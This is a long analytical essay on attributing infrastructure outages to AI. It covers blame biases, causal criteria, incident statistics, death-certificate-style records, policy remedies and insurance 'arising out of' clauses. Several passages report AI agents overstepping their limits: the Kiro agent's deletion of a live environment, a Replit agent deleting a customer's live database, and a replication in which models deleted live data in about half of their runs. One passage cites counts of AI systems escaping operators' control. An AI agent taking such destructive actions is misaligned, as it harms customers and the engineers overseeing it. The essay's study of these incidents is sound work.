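Investigators are also subject to hindsight bias, in which knowing an outcome makes it seem more predictable than it was. In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people about a city that had to decide whether to pay for a bridge operator in winter to reduce the risk of a flood. Of those who judged the decision in advance, 24% thought the city should take this precaution, while 57% of those who learned that a flood had followed thought the city had been negligent not to take it.

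Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even if the person deciding could not have known the result. In 1991, Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the treatment in 21 medical cases. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the proportion who rated the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

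An engineer who approves an AI agent's plan is in a similar position to the anaesthetists. The same approval may seem reasonable if the plan interrupts a service for a minute and reckless if it causes a day-long outage. A company could reduce this bias by mixing the plan with harmless ones and asking engineers who don't know about the outage which ones they would reject. If most of them also approve the plan, the original engineer was probably not unusually careless.

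### Dividing blame between a human and a machine

The best-known experiments on shared blame are about cars. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports five studies in which more than 4,000 participants in total read about a car that killed a pedestrian. In the main cases, a human drove while a machine monitored the driving, or the other way round.

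When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more, whether it was the human or the machine. When the first driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it, they blamed the human more. In the first two studies, the difference was about 17 points on a 100-point scale. Participants also blamed a machine driver less for the same mistake when its supervisor was a human (57 points) than when it was another machine (68 points).

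Awad and colleagues conclude that the public may react too weakly to faults in AI when a human has also made a mistake, and that juries may be too lenient towards carmakers. But in their last study, which used realistic newspaper articles and a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the difference was much smaller, with the human rated only 2.6 points higher than the machine. This supports a bias in the same direction, but not a strong one. Their first three studies combined ratings of blame with ratings of how much each driver caused the death, so those figures can't show whether people thought the machine did less to cause the death or only deserved less blame.

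In the Kiro outage, too, an agent may have planned a harmful step that an engineer failed to stop. If the results for cars apply, readers should have blamed the engineer slightly more than the agent. Yet many headlines put the AI first. Their readers were given a story about AI tools, while participants in the experiments read a neutral description with two named drivers.

A 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in *NEJM AI* asked American adults to act as jurors. In one scenario, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. If the radiologist had not used AI, 56% sided with the patient. If an AI system had missed the bleeding too, 50% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But if the AI had detected the bleeding and the radiologist had disagreed, 73% sided with the patient. People might judge an engineer just as harshly for dismissing an AI reviewer's warning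 before an outage, even if the tool had given hundreds of false alarms.

### The moral crumple zone and the opposite error

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can absorb blame and protect the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators wrongly thought a valve had closed, because the light on their control panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. They still received much of the blame.

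The Uber crash is a less clear case. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, while the human operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The software had failed to recognise a pedestrian and Uber had supervised its operators poorly, so the operator took the blame for more than their own mistakes. But the moral crumple zone applies fully only when the person had little real control, and this operator had been looking at a phone when their job was to watch the road.

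By this standard, Amazon's phrase "user error" may be an example, depending on whether the engineer saw Kiro's plan in time to reject it. Elish chose her cases to explain the idea, so they can't show how common such blame is.

People can also use AI as an excuse. In 2024, Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer that they could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay. Awad and colleagues mention a similar suspicion that American judges rely too much on risk scores when deciding whom to release before trial, because the scores reduce their responsibility if someone they release commits a crime.

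A headline can blame AI even when nobody planned to use AI as an excuse. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 reported incidents involving AI agents and compared the reports with more detailed sources. One headline said an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

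Who explains an outage may affect which mistake is more likely. A company that sells AI agents benefits if people blame the engineer. A bank that uses AI but doesn't sell it may prefer to blame the many flaws that AI has found rather than admit that its own tests were poor.

### Agreement is not accuracy

None of the experiments on blame closely resembles an investigation. Participants are told that both drivers made a mistake, whereas an investigator of the Kiro outage would first have to find out what the engineer saw. Participants also don't risk a lawsuit or losing a customer if they give the wrong answer. The experiments are better evidence of how the public will react to a short news story than of what a careful inquiry would conclude.

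Studies of agreement have a different weakness, because analysts can all agree and still be wrong. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and a second annotator sorted 20 AI failures into six classes and agreed on every one (a kappa of 1). But they worked from the same descriptions, so an error in a description could have misled both. Such errors are common. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of their 253 records, though usually only a number, a date or the name of a model.

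A rule can also produce agreement without making the answer more correct. When a report named several causes, Wang and colleagues used the one closest to the agent's decision. Two language models then labelled each incident, and agreement between them (kappa) ranged from 0.65 to 0.88 across six kinds of label, including the root cause. If the rule had been to choose the cause closest to management, the two sets of labels might have matched just as well but named different causes.

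Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, tried to measure accuracy by comparing participants' results from AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet with an expert analysis. None of the three methods produced satisfactory results. The experts could also have been wrong, so the test measures only how closely participants agreed with them.

An experiment provides a better check. In 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, and Wang and colleagues traced this to software tests that used the same database as the live site. They built one version of the system with the shared database and another with a separate database for tests. Current AI models deleted the live data in about half of their runs on the first version and in none of 15 runs on the second. This is good evidence that the shared database mattered, regardless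 of how many analysts would have named it as a cause. The agent may still be partly to blame, since the models left the data alone in the other half of their runs on the first version.

### A test of agreement on AI's part in outages

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether analysts agree on AI's part in outages. Wang and colleagues included only incidents in which an AI agent acted, and the study of AI services covered only failures of those services. Neither tested whether analysts can tell if AI made a difference in an outage. Existing databases are a poor basis for such a test because, as Ezell and colleagues point out, they lack activity logs and details of the systems involved.

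A suitable study could work as follows:

1. Researchers prepare complete files on 80 outages. Companies supply half of them, and the researchers stage the rest in a test system, where they can rerun each outage without the AI.
2. They assign 60 trained analysts to four groups of 15. One group uses the but-for test with a fixed baseline, and the others use the root-cause view, CAST and an involvement standard.
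3. Each analyst reads 16 files and decides whether the outage counts as caused by AI under the assigned rule, and what role the AI played. Three analysts from each group therefore read every file.
4. Another set of analysts reads some of the staged files with one detail changed, so that an engineer wrote the faulty code instead of a model. If they consider the same code less important, the original analysts were probably treating AI's mistakes more severely.
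5. The researchers calculate agreement within each group and between groups, and compare the but-for group's answers on the staged outages with the results of the reruns.

At two hours per file, each analyst would need 32 hours. A full CAST analysis takes more than two hours, so the researchers would have to supply the control structures, as in the Uber study.

The number of outages matters as much as the number of analysts. If two analysts judged 20 outages and kappa was 0.6, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.95. With 80 outages, the range would be about 0.42 to 0.78, and a third analyst would narrow it further.

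If analysts using the same criterion mostly agreed but those using different criteria reached different answers, the dispute would be about the criterion, and a regulator could largely settle it by choosing one. If analysts using the same criterion disagreed, the regulator would also have to define it more precisely or require companies to keep better records. Companies may refuse to supply their files, but the study could begin with the staged outages alone.

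## How the choice of criterion changes the statistics and the policy

The criterion a regulator chooses for AI-caused outages largely determines how many it counts. Of the six outages from earlier sections, between zero and four would count, depending on the criterion and on unpublished facts. These totals can influence which laws politicians propose, and insurers now have their own reasons to argue over whether AI was involved.

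### Six outages and four criteria

The but-for column in the table compares the AI's work with the same work done without AI. The raised-rate column shows whether such outages become more common when companies use AI the way this one did.

| Outage | But-for | Root cause | Raised rate | Any involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | No. Microsoft says AI tooling did not cause the faulty change | No. A defect in a Windows update | No. No known use of AI in the chain | No, on Microsoft's account |
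| Air traffic | No. A technician forced an installation through | No. The installation or incompatible equipment | No. No known use of AI in the chain | No. The FAA's AI system had no known path to the failure |
| JPMorgan Chase | Unknown. The upgrade may have fixed a flaw that AI found | No. A mistake in a software upgrade, according to its chief executive | Unknown. Nobody has compared banks that patch at different speeds | Unknown. A senator's spokesperson says yes, but the bank has not |
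| NSA | Unknown, for the same reason | Unknown. The agency mentioned only maintenance | Unknown. No figures exist | Unknown. The agency has not confirmed it |
| Kiro | Yes, probably. An engineer would have had to come up with the deletion | No. Broad permissions and a missing approval | Unknown. Amazon has published no rates | Yes. Amazon agrees that an AI tool was involved |
| Cloudflare | Unknown. A detector without AI could also have outgrown a size limit | No. A careless query and a program that crashed | Unknown. Nobody has compared detectors with and without AI | Yes. The program that crashed was part of an AI product |
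| Yes / no / unknown | 1 / 2 / 3 | 0 / 5 / 1 | 0 / 2 / 4 | 2 / 2 / 2 |

AI caused between one and four of the six outages by the but-for test, and either none or one by the root-cause test, depending on whether the unknown answers turn out to be yes or no.

The root-cause column contains no "yes", probably because investigators looking for a root cause stop at something they can correct, and there is nearly always a permission, a test or a limit that would have contained the failure. A regulator that counted only root causes might report no AI outages for years, even if agents regularly deleted live systems.

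The answers in some cells depend on exactly what we ask. Cloudflare's but-for answer changes to yes if we imagine it with no bot detector at all, rather than with a bot detector that doesn't use AI. A cautious statistician might also write "unknown" throughout the raised-rate column, because heavy use of AI can overload the people who check human work.

The unknowns for JPMorgan and the NSA may never be resolved. Forlini reports that Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote on X that a "deluge of patches" was behind some of the recent outages. But he did not say which ones, and his company sells protection against the attacks that the patches are meant to prevent. Crosscheck rates the wider claim that AI-accelerated patching caused the November outages as unproven.

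The totals also give every outage equal weight. The Kiro outage is the only probable yes in the but-for column, and Amazon says no customer contacted the company about it. The Microsoft outage is a no in every column, but it led to nearly 3.9 million complaints on Downdetector. A regulator that counted complaints instead of outages would therefore find that AI had caused almost none of the harm, unless it also attributed the Cloudflare outage to AI.

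These six outages are not a representative sample, since most are well known because people suspected AI. To estimate how often AI causes outages, a regulator would have to classify all large outages, which creates a different problem.

### How coding errors swamp rare events

Suppose there are 1,000 large outages in a year and AI caused 20 of them, by whatever criterion the regulator uses. Suppose also that coders recognise 80% of those 20 and wrongly flag 5% of the rest, which would be good work given how much trained analysts disagree in experiments. They would flag 16 outages correctly and 49 wrongly. The published total would be 65, more than three times the true number, and about three quarters of the outages in it would have had other causes.

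The errors matter so much because AI-caused outages are rare in this example. If AI had caused 300 of the 1,000 outages, the same coders would have attributed 275 to AI, and only 35 of those attributions, or 13%, would have been wrong.

Now suppose that a week of bad news coverage about AI makes coders quicker to suspect it, so they wrongly attribute 8% of the other outages to AI. The total rises 45%, to about 94, although AI caused no more outages than before. If AI-caused outages had really doubled to 40 and the coders had stayed as careful as before, the total would have risen only to 80. Someone who saw only the totals would wrongly conclude that AI caused more outages in the first case than in the second.

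This can also make a useless law look effective. If lawmakers passed one after the bad week and the coders then returned to their old habits, the total would fall from 94 to 65, and the law's supporters could cite the drop of almost a third.

Statisticians can correct for such errors if they know how common the errors are. Let *N* be the number of outages, *C* the number flagged, *s* the share of true cases that coders recognise and *f* the share of other outages that they wrongly flag. The true share of AI-caused outages is then approximately

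*p* = (*C*/*N* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

With 65 flags, this gives (0.065 − 0.05)/(0.8 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is right. But a small error in *f* changes the estimate a lot. If the regulator believes *f* is 4%, it will conclude that AI caused 33 outages, and if it believes *f* is 6%, it will conclude that AI caused 7.

It is hard to know *f* that precisely. If the regulator gave coders 200 outages that certainly had nothing to do with AI and they flagged 10, the 95% interval for *f* would run from about 2.4% to 9%. The corrected number of AI-caused outages could then be anything from 0 to about 53.

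Rechecking the flagged outages works better. A second team with access to the companies' logs would have only 65 files to read and could remove most of the 49 false ones. It should also check a random sample of the unflagged outages, since the first team missed 4 true cases. Another option is to have two coders read every file and count only the outages that both flag. If their mistakes were independent, the total would be about 15, with only two or three wrong. But coders who have read the same headlines will tend to make the same mistakes, so more errors would probably remain.

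The headline that blamed AI for a list of outages, including the air-traffic ground stop, shows how failures get wrongly attributed to AI. Newsroom America summarizes a similar error outside infrastructure, in which a tracker of AI failures listed a court case even though the lawyer had denied using AI for the passage in question and the court never established that AI had produced it.

### What the current totals measure

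The AI Incident Database numbers incidents in the order its editors add them, and it had reached number 1697 by 19 September 2026. The Kiro outage is number 1442. The press linked that outage to AI only in February, so the editors apparently assigned about 255 more numbers in at most seven months.

This growth reflects the editors' work as well as AI's harms. The incidents they added in September included one that a local station had reported in 2022, in which a Kansas police lieutenant used a licence-plate reader to watch his estranged wife. They also added a 2024 knife attack in Zurich that the attacker had reportedly planned with ChatGPT. A chart of entries by month would show both as events of September 2026.

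The AI Incident Database also depends on what journalists cover. In a roundup of incidents from February to April 2026, its editors explain that deepfake scams are prominent among new entries because they are prominent in the news. They also noticed a "pronounced cluster" of incidents involving AI agents. The cluster could mean agents were causing more harm, reporters had become more interested in them, or both.

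The OECD's monitor collects incidents automatically from news articles, and the OECD calls it a monitor of "media discourse". According to its website, AI incidents seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The share can fall even when the number of incidents rises. If 100 of 5,000 articles about AI concern incidents one year and 150 of 10,000 the next, the share falls from 2% to 1.5% while the number of incident articles rises by half.

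*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Some shares are rising, some are falling and some come and go. These shares are useful for studying press attention. But if reports about deepfakes tripled, the share of any theme that covered outages would fall even if outages were as frequent as before.

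Dedicated observatories can collect more cases, but their totals also need careful reading. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs one for incidents in which AI systems escape their operators' control. It recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 so far that year, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). If the yearly total covers January to July, the first five months averaged 240, so the near doubling partly reflects an unusually quiet June, and July was about 28% above the earlier average. The break-in at Hugging Face also happened in July and may have led people to report more incidents.

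All these collections miss incidents that companies don't disclose. The public might not have heard of the Kiro outage if Amazon employees hadn't spoken to a newspaper. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cites an Axios report that AI companies knew of tens of thousands of security incidents involving agents. Most are not known to have caused harm. But if there were 20,000 and only one in a hundred had caused harm, that would add 200 cases to a public database that has assigned about 1,700 incident numbers in its history.

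The totals also lack a denominator. A doubling of incidents involving agents would be alarming if companies used agents as much as before, but reassuring if they used them five times as much. For outages, a regulator would need at least the total number of large outages and a measure of AI use, such as the number of changes agents make to live systems. Companies have this information, but incident databases that rely on press reports do not.

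### What death certificates can teach

Health statisticians have long had to deal with deaths that have several causes. On the international death certificate form, a doctor first records the chain of events that led to the death. The immediate cause goes on the top line, and each line below gives the cause of the one above. The lowest entry is normally the underlying cause, the disease or injury that started the chain. A second part of the form lists other conditions that contributed.

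For example, a woman with diabetes falls, breaks her hip, and dies of pneumonia in hospital. The first part of her death certificate lists pneumonia, due to a broken hip, due to a fall, and the second part lists diabetes. The main statistics count her death only under the fall, so that each death appears once. Researchers who study diabetes can still find her death, because diabetes is on the certificate.

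If the anonymous sources are right about the Kiro outage, the chain would be that Cost Explorer was unavailable due to the deletion of its environment, which was due to a command from an AI agent. The broad permissions and the missing approval would go in the second part. AI would be the underlying cause, although Amazon named access control as the root cause. The format doesn't settle which attribution is right, but it records both factors.

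American statistics on drug overdoses use both parts of the death certificate. They count deaths "involving" each drug, so a death from heroin and fentanyl counts once under each, and the numbers for individual drugs add up to more than the total number of deaths. In 2014, about a fifth of the certificates for overdose deaths named no specific drug. Recorded deaths for individual drugs rose partly because examiners began naming drugs more often. Similarly, if companies start to record which code an AI wrote, the recorded number of outages involving AI will rise even if AI is no more dangerous than before.

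Changing the rules can have a similar effect. In 1984, statisticians in England and Wales began to select pneumonia less often as the underlying cause of death when the certificate also mentioned another serious disease. Recorded pneumonia deaths fell sharply, then rose again when the statisticians returned to the earlier practice in 1993. In August 2020, the British government stopped counting deaths in England as COVID-19 deaths if they occurred more than 28 days after a positive test, which immediately reduced the United Kingdom's official death toll by more than 5,000. A rule that counts outages within a day of an AI agent's action would be just as sensitive to the length of that window.

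People also misread lists of several causes. In the same month, American health authorities reported that COVID-19 was the only cause on 6% of the death certificates that mentioned it. Many people on social media concluded that only 6% of these patients had died of it. But the other certificates often listed conditions that COVID-19 had caused, such as pneumonia, or a chronic illness that the patient could have lived with for years. Readers could make the same mistake with an outage report that lists AI alongside five other factors, even though a longer list does not make any factor less necessary to the outage.

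### What an outage record should contain

An outage record could use the format of a death certificate, with a chain of events and a list of contributing factors, and add five fields about AI. The table shows those five fields for three of the outages.

| Field | Kiro | JPMorgan Chase | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's role | Agent that issued the harmful command | Possibly the finder of a flaw | Model whose supporting software failed |
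| Strength of contribution | Necessary, together with broad permissions | Unknown | Possibly none |
| Baseline | An engineer doing the same repair | The bank's upgrades without flaws found by AI | A bot detector without AI |
| Confidence | Moderate, from anonymous sources | Low, from a spokesperson who was not at the bank | High for the events, low for the comparison |
| Who made the judgement | Outsiders, and Amazon disagrees | Outsiders | Outsiders, using the company's report |

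A four-level scale is enough to record how strongly AI contributed to a failure. AI may have been sufficient to cause it alone, necessary together with other factors, responsible only for making the outage longer or worse, or present without any effect. Percentages depend on how many other factors the investigator lists, so they would look more precise than they are.

The record should include the baseline because the strength means little without it. If two analysts disagree about Cloudflare, readers can then see whether they disagree about the events or only about what to compare the detector with.

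The last field is easy to leave out, but it matters because readers will trust an engineer with the logs more than an automatic classifier that has only read a news article. The record should allow more than one judgement, each with a date. Microsoft changed its explanation within two days, so a record that nobody could revise would have kept the wrong one.

The first field may need more detail for outages caused by patches. Forlini lists open questions about the November outages, such as whether an AI tool had exaggerated how serious the flaws were, whether it had recommended many changes at once, and whether managers were pushing their teams to adopt AI as fast as possible. More detail would separate cases where the tool gave bad advice by exaggerating the danger from cases where it was right and only found the flaw, but managers set an unreasonable deadline.

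With these fields, a regulator does not have to choose one criterion in advance. Those who favour the involvement standard can count every record in which AI had a role, while those who favour the but-for test can count only the records in which AI's contribution was necessary compared with a given baseline, leaving out low-confidence judgements. If the gap between the two totals grows, AI is probably playing a role in more outages without being necessary to more of them.

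The fields would also add work for companies while they are repairing their systems. The first report could cover only AI's role and who made that judgement, and the final report could cover the rest.

### Four diagnoses and four remedies

After the outages of November 2026, people in Washington disagreed about what had gone wrong, and their diagnoses pointed to different remedies.

| Diagnosis | Remedy | Outages it might have prevented |
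|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and upgrades went wrong | Advance notice of major upgrades | Perhaps JPMorgan and the NSA |
| New network equipment was unsafe, or badly installed | A pause on installing it | Air traffic |
| Critical systems are too old | More money for air-traffic control | Perhaps air traffic |
| AI finds flaws faster than people can safely fix them | Federal regulation of AI | Perhaps JPMorgan and the NSA |

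Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, gave the first diagnosis at a House hearing on 18 November, where he called the failures "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). Officials also mentioned patching (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*).

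If maintenance was the problem, operators of critical systems could be required to announce major upgrades to regulators and to the companies that depend on them. Banks could then avoid upgrading connected systems on the same day and have staff ready to undo a bad change. Advance notice would have done little about Microsoft's July update, which caused no visible trouble for more than three months. Notice periods can also delay urgent patches, and a leaked announcement could show attackers which systems were still vulnerable.

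Thirteen Democratic senators focused on the air-traffic equipment. In a letter, they asked the FAA to stop installing the new devices until it had dealt with concerns about safety and reliability (Ryan, 2026, *Senators Urge FAA to Pause Router Installations Following Ground Stop*). According to the senators, L3Harris planned to install 3,648 devices and had installed 400, of which 69 were in operation.

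The day before news of the letter, Transportation Secretary Duffy had said that investigators did not yet know whether the equipment or its installation was at fault. A pause was reasonable because it would prevent a repeat whichever was at fault, and the FAA could lift it once it knew more. The FAA had instead disabled a similar function on about 60 other devices and had not announced a wider suspension. This remedy was less disruptive, but it relied more on investigators having correctly identified the dangerous function.

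Duffy also kept asking Congress for more money to modernise air-traffic control. Tangermann reports that Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, said "new technology" was going on top of "really old computer systems" and overwhelming them. That diagnosis supports Duffy's request. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, likewise expects businesses to struggle with ageing systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws in them.

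Old systems are a problem, but the ground stop happened while technicians were replacing old equipment. Spending the money only on faster replacement could have caused more such failures. Some of it would have to go to tests and to network controls that stop one site from flooding the rest. Duffy's department would receive the money, which is a reason to examine its case carefully.

Senator Warner favoured the fourth diagnosis. Thompson (2026) reports in *Warner on recent tech outages* that Warner saw no evidence of an "AI-generated attack" but said that AI was driving a surge in vulnerabilities, and called for federal regulation. One possible rule would give defenders some months of early access to a model that is very good at finding flaws. This might have eased the pressure on JPMorgan and the NSA if they really were rushing to fix such flaws. On the known facts, no AI regulation would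 have prevented the ground stop or the Microsoft outage.

Clayton and Warner could both be right. Clayton described the work staff were doing when the systems failed, and Warner explained why they had so much of it. A form with a single cause code could record only one of these accounts. If the code was "maintenance", the statistics would omit AI, and some of the evidence for Warner's proposal would be lost.

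Some remedies make sense under all four diagnoses. Jeff Collins, who runs the technology company WanAware, complained to Forlini that AI finds flaws at "machine speed" while testing and deployment are "stuck at human speed". Faster automated tests and better barriers between regions would help with code written by AI, code written by people, and patches for flaws found by AI. A regulator can require both without deciding what AI caused. The criterion matters much more for rules that apply only to AI, such as a ban on agents with access to live systems, because the benefit of such rules depends on how many outages would not have happened without AI.

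### Insurance and the words "arising out of"

Insurers also have to decide when AI caused a loss. Until recently, most policies did not mention AI, so they covered losses from it by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers had the same problem with hacking about twenty years ago, when ordinary policies turned out to cover data breaches that insurers had not priced in. They responded by excluding such losses and selling separate cyber insurance.

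In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms in the United States, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability policies. These policies pay when a business injures someone or damages property. One of the forms, CG4047, excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a trained model that can create content or responses, including code.

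Insurers have good reason to worry that a single AI error could cause many losses at once. They usually rely on losses being mostly independent, and they have little past data on this risk. Lyons gives the example of an AI vision system on a production line that passes thousands of defective products before anyone notices, where a human inspector might have missed one. Similarly, a coding model could repeat one mistake in the software of hundreds of customers.

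Generative AI exclusions are spreading. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 2,369 records of them in force and no replacement cover from state-regulated insurers. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, warns that businesses using generative AI in any of their work may now have gaps in cover that their brokers have not noticed.

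The size of these gaps depends on how courts read the words "arising out of", and American courts often read them broadly. The Texas Supreme Court explained in 2004 that the phrase requires only but-for causation, while "due to" requires a more direct link. In a California case from 1999, a defective hatch on a cinema's roof injured a contractor's employee. The contractor's policy covered the cinema for liability arising out of the contractor's work. The court held that the policy applied because the employee was there to do that work, although the work was unrelated to the defect.

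The California case concerned what a policy covers, and courts tend to read such clauses generously. They read exclusions more narrowly and usually resolve real ambiguity in the customer's favour, so it is uncertain how they will apply the CG4047 exclusion. But on the Texas reading, the exclusion could apply even if an AI only found a flaw. If a hospital rushed to patch a flaw that a model had found, and the patch disabled equipment and injured a patient, the injury would not have happened without generative AI. The insurer could then accurately call it an AI loss, even though the hospital could also accurately call it a maintenance error.

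Futurism, which published Tangermann's article, also carried a report that the Microsoft outage had caused the poisoning of 15 hotel guests. In the variant where an AI wrote the July change, a hotel's insurer could argue that such injuries arose out of generative AI, even though the hotel had never used any. The hotel would reply that the exclusion was meant for its own use of AI. The hotel's reading is more sensible, and insurers could avoid the dispute by writing it into the form.

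The definition of generative AI is also open to dispute. Kiro clearly meets it because it writes code. Cloudflare's bot detector only calculates a score, which most people would not call generative, but an insurer might argue that a score is a "response".

Most losses from outages are lost sales and wasted time. General liability policies usually don't cover these, so cyber and business interruption policies matter more. If insurers put equally broad wording into those policies, disputes over AI's part in outages will involve much larger sums. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are instead starting to state explicitly that they cover AI, while American insurers still focus on exclusions.

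### Who gains from blaming AI

These rules give people reasons to claim or deny that AI played a part in a failure, and those reasons have little to do with what happened. A company whose American policy excludes losses from AI wants its outage classed as an ordinary software failure, while its insurer wants it classed as an AI failure. These incentives are reversed under a British policy that covers only losses from AI, so a multinational with both policies could argue both positions about the same outage.

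Sellers of AI want to protect their products, and under the AI Act a provider can avoid reporting an incident if it finds no likely causal link between its system and the incident. Journalists know that AI in a headline attracts readers. A customer who wants compensation may look for an AI supplier with more money than the company that ran the service.

These motives help predict common errors. Statistics based on companies' own reports will probably understate AI's role, while databases based on press coverage may overstate it in famous outages and omit it in obscure ones.

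The incentives also affect what evidence companies keep. In most American states, the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. A company that doesn't record which code an AI wrote makes this harder, so a broad exclusion rewards poor record-keeping. Insurers could prevent this by making such records a condition of cover, or by charging less to companies that keep them. They would then also have the data to price the risk instead of excluding it.

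Regulators could separate the account of an outage from the dispute over who pays for it. American law bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports, including its findings of probable cause, as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but allows the use of its investigators' factual reports. Under a similar rule for outages, a company could tell the regulator that the outage probably would not have happened without its agent, and insurers and customers could not use that conclusion against it in court. They could still obtain the logs and draw their own conclusions.
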